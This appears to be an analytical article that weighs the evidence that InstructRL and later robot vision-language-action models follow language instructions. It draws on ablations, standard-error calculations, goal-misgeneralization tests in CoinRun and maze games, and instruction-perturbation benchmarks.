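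A policy without instructions can find the right sphere that reliably only if the right colour is always the same. Liu and colleagues therefore probably followed Guhur and colleagues in using one variation of each task. The fixed instruction in haoliuhl's sample command is consistent with this. If so, the instruction gave the robot no information about what to do, and something else must explain the 34-point gain.

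The words may change how M3AE processes the image. For example, "wine bottle" may strengthen the features of the bottle even if the sentence never varies. An image without text is also less familiar input for M3AE. Strengthening the image features would be a benefit of joint encoding, but it cannot explain why CLIP-RL lost 15.8 points. CLIP-RL encodes the sentence separately, so a fixed sentence adds the same numbers to every input, and a network can learn such constants without any text.

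Alternatively, a single policy may have learned all ten tasks and needed the sentence to identify the current one. The first version of the preprint describes a multi-task comparison on these ten tasks. When Guhur and colleagues ran that experiment with HiveFormer, its average fell from 83.3 per cent to 64.2 without instructions. But its score on the wine task hardly changed (71.2 per cent with instructions and 68.5 without), presumably because none of the other nine tasks involves a wine bottle, so the images identify the task. Neither explanation fits InstructRL's results well, so the 34 points are poor evidence that the policy follows instructions. A more direct test would be to change the sentence, keep the scene the same, and check whether the arm does something different.

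### New button sequences

The button task comes close to such a test, because the same three buttons can require different sequences depending on the instruction. Even if a policy that ignored the words were given the number of buttons to press, it would be right in only a third of one-button episodes and a sixth of two- or three-button episodes.

The task has 200 variations, with different colours and orders. Guhur and colleagues trained HiveFormer on 100 of them and tested it on 100 others, and Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of test with InstructRL. These are the success rates on unseen variations, in per cent:

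| Demonstrations per variation | HiveFormer | InstructRL | Lead | Standard error of lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.1 | 81.5 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 83.3 | 89.4 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 86.4 | 88.9 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The last column assumes 500 test episodes for each score. For success rates p₁ and p₂, it is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/500 + p₂(1 − p₂)/500 )

With ten or 50 demonstrations per variation, InstructRL's lead is about three times its standard error. With 100, it is only 1.2 times, so luck in the test episodes could easily explain it. The slight fall in InstructRL's own score between 50 and 100 demonstrations is also within the margin of error. InstructRL's advantage is therefore clear only with the two smaller sets, and even the smallest has 1,000 demonstrations, ten for each of 100 variations.

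Both policies score far above a third, so they must be using the words. Only the combination of colours is new to them in this test. RLBench's single-button task has 18 colours. If the sequence task has about as many, 100 training variations of one to three colours each will mention every colour about ten times, and a test instruction will contain no new words. The pressing movement is familiar as well. But 18 colours allow 18 × 17 × 16 = 4,896 sequences of three different colours, so memorising the training sequences would not be enough. The policy must have learned, at least roughly, that a colour word refers to a button and that the order of the words gives the order of the presses. This is a narrow form of generalization, and the test doesn't show how InstructRL would cope with an unfamiliar object, action or phrasing.

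The phrasing of instructions can greatly affect a policy's success rate. Guhur and colleagues trained HiveFormer on template sentences and then tested it with human-written instructions. With 100 demonstrations per variation, success on unseen button sequences fell from 86.4 per cent to 74.0. On a task of stacking coloured cubes in a given order, it fell from 56.4 per cent to 24.2. Liu and colleagues tested InstructRL only with template sentences.

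The variety of the training data also matters. When Guhur and colleagues trained HiveFormer from scratch on a real arm, using ten variations of the button task, it succeeded in 86.7 per cent of trials on those ten but 13.3 per cent on ten new ones. When they trained it in simulation first, it succeeded in 85.7 per cent of trials on the new ones. A network can memorise ten sequences, so training on ten does little to teach it which button each word refers to.

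### Longer instructions

Liu and colleagues also rewrote the instructions for two tasks, pushing buttons and screwing in a light bulb, as step-by-step directions. For three buttons, the default sentence has 14 words and the longest version has 58. The longest version directs the robot to move the gripper closer to the red button, push the button down, pull the gripper up, and so on for each colour. The comparison included BERT-RL, a variant of CLIP-RL with a BERT text encoder and an image network trained from scratch. Success rates are in per cent:

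| Task and method | Default | Short detailed | Long detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push buttons: BERT-RL | 41.3 | 43.1 | 46.1 |
| Push buttons: CLIP-RL | 45.4 | 51.2 | not tested |
| Push buttons: InstructRL | 52.6 | 53.2 | 63.7 |
| Light bulb in: BERT-RL | 13.6 | 12.2 | 15.9 |
| Light bulb in: CLIP-RL | 16.4 | 20.2 | not tested |
| Light bulb in: InstructRL | 22.6 | 26.1 | 31.8 |

If each score comes from 500 episodes, InstructRL's gains from longer instructions are more than three times their standard errors. BERT-RL's gains are not clearly different from zero, so the evidence for the group's claim that longer instructions help "across all methods" is weak.

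CLIP-RL has no score for the long instructions because CLIP limits text length. But the three-button example printed in the paper has 58 words and seven commas, so it would probably have fit. The researchers might have been able to test CLIP-RL with the same sentences on at least the button task.

The preprint's introduction calls the detailed instructions "human-written", but its experiments section says they were generated from a template. They therefore lack the variation in wording and detail that people would produce. The long version also adds no information about the episode, because the template can be filled in from the colours and their order alone, and the scripted demonstrations follow much the same steps each time.

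It is therefore unclear why the longer text helped. InstructRL averages the vectors of words and image patches, so a longer instruction makes up more of the average. The default three-button sentence makes up about 6 per cent, the short detailed version 15 per cent and the long one 20 per cent. This can explain at most part of the improvement, because the short detailed version more than doubled the share but gained only 0.6 points on the button task.

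The score with default instructions is also surprisingly low. InstructRL pressed the right buttons in 52.6 per cent of episodes here, compared with at least 97.8 per cent in the test on seen variations and at least 81.5 per cent on unseen ones. Even the best score with long instructions is lower than both. The group must have trained or tested the policies differently in this experiment, and the longer text may have partly made up for a handicap absent from the other experiments.

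### The wrong goal

In 2023, Kim and colleagues, including Hao Liu, Lisa Lee and Kimin Lee, found a weakness in InstructRL while testing a new method. They were studying goal misgeneralization, in which a policy competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting because that goal also fit its training data.

The main example is CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps to collect a coin. In the demonstrations, the coin is always at the far right of the level. The instruction is "The goal is to collect the coin", but a policy that learns only to run to the right will match the demonstrations just as well. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, such a policy may run past it. The instruction describes the correct goal, but it never changes during training, so behavioural cloning does not penalise a policy for ignoring it.

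Two maze games pose the same problem. In Maze I, the policy learns to reach a yellow cheese that is always in the top right corner, and is then tested with the cheese elsewhere. In Maze II, it learns to reach a yellow diagonal line, and in the test it must choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The instruction is to reach the line, but a policy that learned to look for yellow will go to the gem.

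The new method, Adaptive Return-conditioned Policy (ARP), converts the instruction into a reward that changes as the character moves. At each step, CLIP encodes the current image oₜ and the instruction x, and the reward is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

rₜ = cos( f(oₜ), g(x) )

Here f is the image encoder and g is the text encoder. The program labels each step of a demonstration with the return Rₜ, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. It then uses behavioural cloning to train a policy to copy the demonstrator's action, given the images so far and the return. At test time, the researchers set the target return to the 90th percentile of those in the demonstrations, and the program updates it as rewards come in. The similarity tends to rise as the character approaches the coin, wherever the coin is, so the policy has a signal that depends on the coin and not just on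 the layout of the level.

Kim and colleagues tested one version with CLIP unchanged (ARP-DT) and another with small added layers trained on the demonstrations (ARP-DT+). The extra training makes the reward smoother over time and less sensitive to backgrounds. All scores are success rates relative to an expert agent trained for the same setting. Both versions beat InstructRL in the test settings of all three games, although ARP-DT was about level with it in training. ARP only partly solved the problem, since ARP-DT+ still fell from 90.3 per cent in training to 72.4 in the CoinRun test, from 75.5 to 36.1 in Maze I, and from 64.2 to 41.0 in Maze II.

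In one of two further tests with new instructions, a blue gem replaced the coin and the instruction changed to match. InstructRL scored 64.0 per cent, ARP-DT 77.1 and ARP-DT+ 79.1. These scores are limited evidence of language understanding because the gem was the only target. A policy could succeed by collecting whatever was there, or by running into the gem while moving right.

The other test, Maze III, depends more on following the instruction. The maze contains a yellow gem, a red straight line and a red diagonal line, and the instruction asks for the red diagonal line. InstructRL scored 21.2 per cent, ARP-DT 33.3 and ARP-DT+ 38.4. Suppose a policy reached one of the three objects in 64 per cent of episodes, about ARP-DT+'s success rate in training, and chose which one at random. It would score about 21 per cent. InstructRL's score is therefore roughly what it would be if the instruction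 had no effect on its choice, though it may have reached an object more or less often than this assumes.

The researchers also replaced the instruction in ARP's reward with an irrelevant sentence about a conference venue in New Orleans. Performance dropped sharply in both training and test settings, which shows that ARP depends on the content of the text. In another experiment, a version of InstructRL was given a picture of the goal, but it still did worse in all three games than ARP-DT, which had only a sentence. This suggests that InstructRL's trouble is not specific to language. When demonstrations fit two goals equally well, a policy may not learn to use a sentence or picture that identifies the right one.

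These results are weaker evidence of how InstructRL would behave on a robot. The tests were games, and each training environment had only one instruction, so attending to the wording did not help in training. InstructRL did learn to use the instructions in the button task, where the wording determines the right action. Both methods used the M3AE encoder, but ARP also had the benefit of a second pretrained model, CLIP. Researchers who propose a new method have an incentive to make it look good, but the ARP team included people who had built InstructRL, so a badly configured baseline is less likely than usual.

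Kim and colleagues ran one robot experiment, but it did not use InstructRL. They trained on RLBench's cup task with the cup in one region of the table and tested with it in another. ARP with the adapted version of CLIP succeeded 50.9 per cent of the time, compared with 20.4 per cent for a baseline that used no text. With CLIP unchanged, ARP did about as well as the baseline. Nobody has measured how much goal misgeneralization affects InstructRL on RLBench.

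### Changing the instruction in newer robot models

Researchers have since changed the instructions given to much larger vision-language-action models and found similar problems. Several used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark whose test tasks closely resemble its training tasks. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei, Wang and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on one set of tasks, which involve moving a particular object, and dropped substantially only on long tasks. When the researchers kept the scene but asked for a different object, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that replacing the instruction with random letters barely changed a robot's movements.

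When Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions without changing the task, success fell by between 14 and 50 points across the ten models. The words therefore had some effect, and their conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely goes too far as a general statement. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested two newer models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Removing the instruction or swapping directions such as left and right had a large effect on the predicted movements, while replacing a word with a more general one or naming an object that was not in the scene had relatively little. The experiment did not test whether the models interpreted the words correctly.

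A likely cause is that training scenes often reveal the task. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6 per cent of episodes on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for the same design with instructions. Instructions added little because the model could usually infer the task from the image, much as a CoinRun policy can succeed in training by running right.

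In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied instructions about how to do a task, which makes their work the closest parallel to InstructRL's long-instruction test. They collected 390 failed episodes from three general-purpose models and reran each one. Retries with the same instruction and a different random seed succeeded in 28.2 per cent of cases. Retries with a written correction added to the instruction succeeded in only 12.8 per cent, about the same as when the correction's advice was reversed (11.8 per cent). InstructRL's long instructions did help, but its policies had probably trained on sentences of the same form, while the three general-purpose models had mostly seen one short instruction per demonstration.

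Park and colleagues suspected that this format was part of the problem, so they retrained models on the same demonstrations with a separate description for each segment of the movement. In about 84 per cent of episodes, the retrained models moved in the direction a correction specified, compared with about 53 per cent for models trained on the original instructions and 50 per cent expected by chance. Task success did not consistently improve. Success in other tasks depended on details given only in the instruction, such as which path to take around a transparent barrier, and none of the models followed these details reliably.
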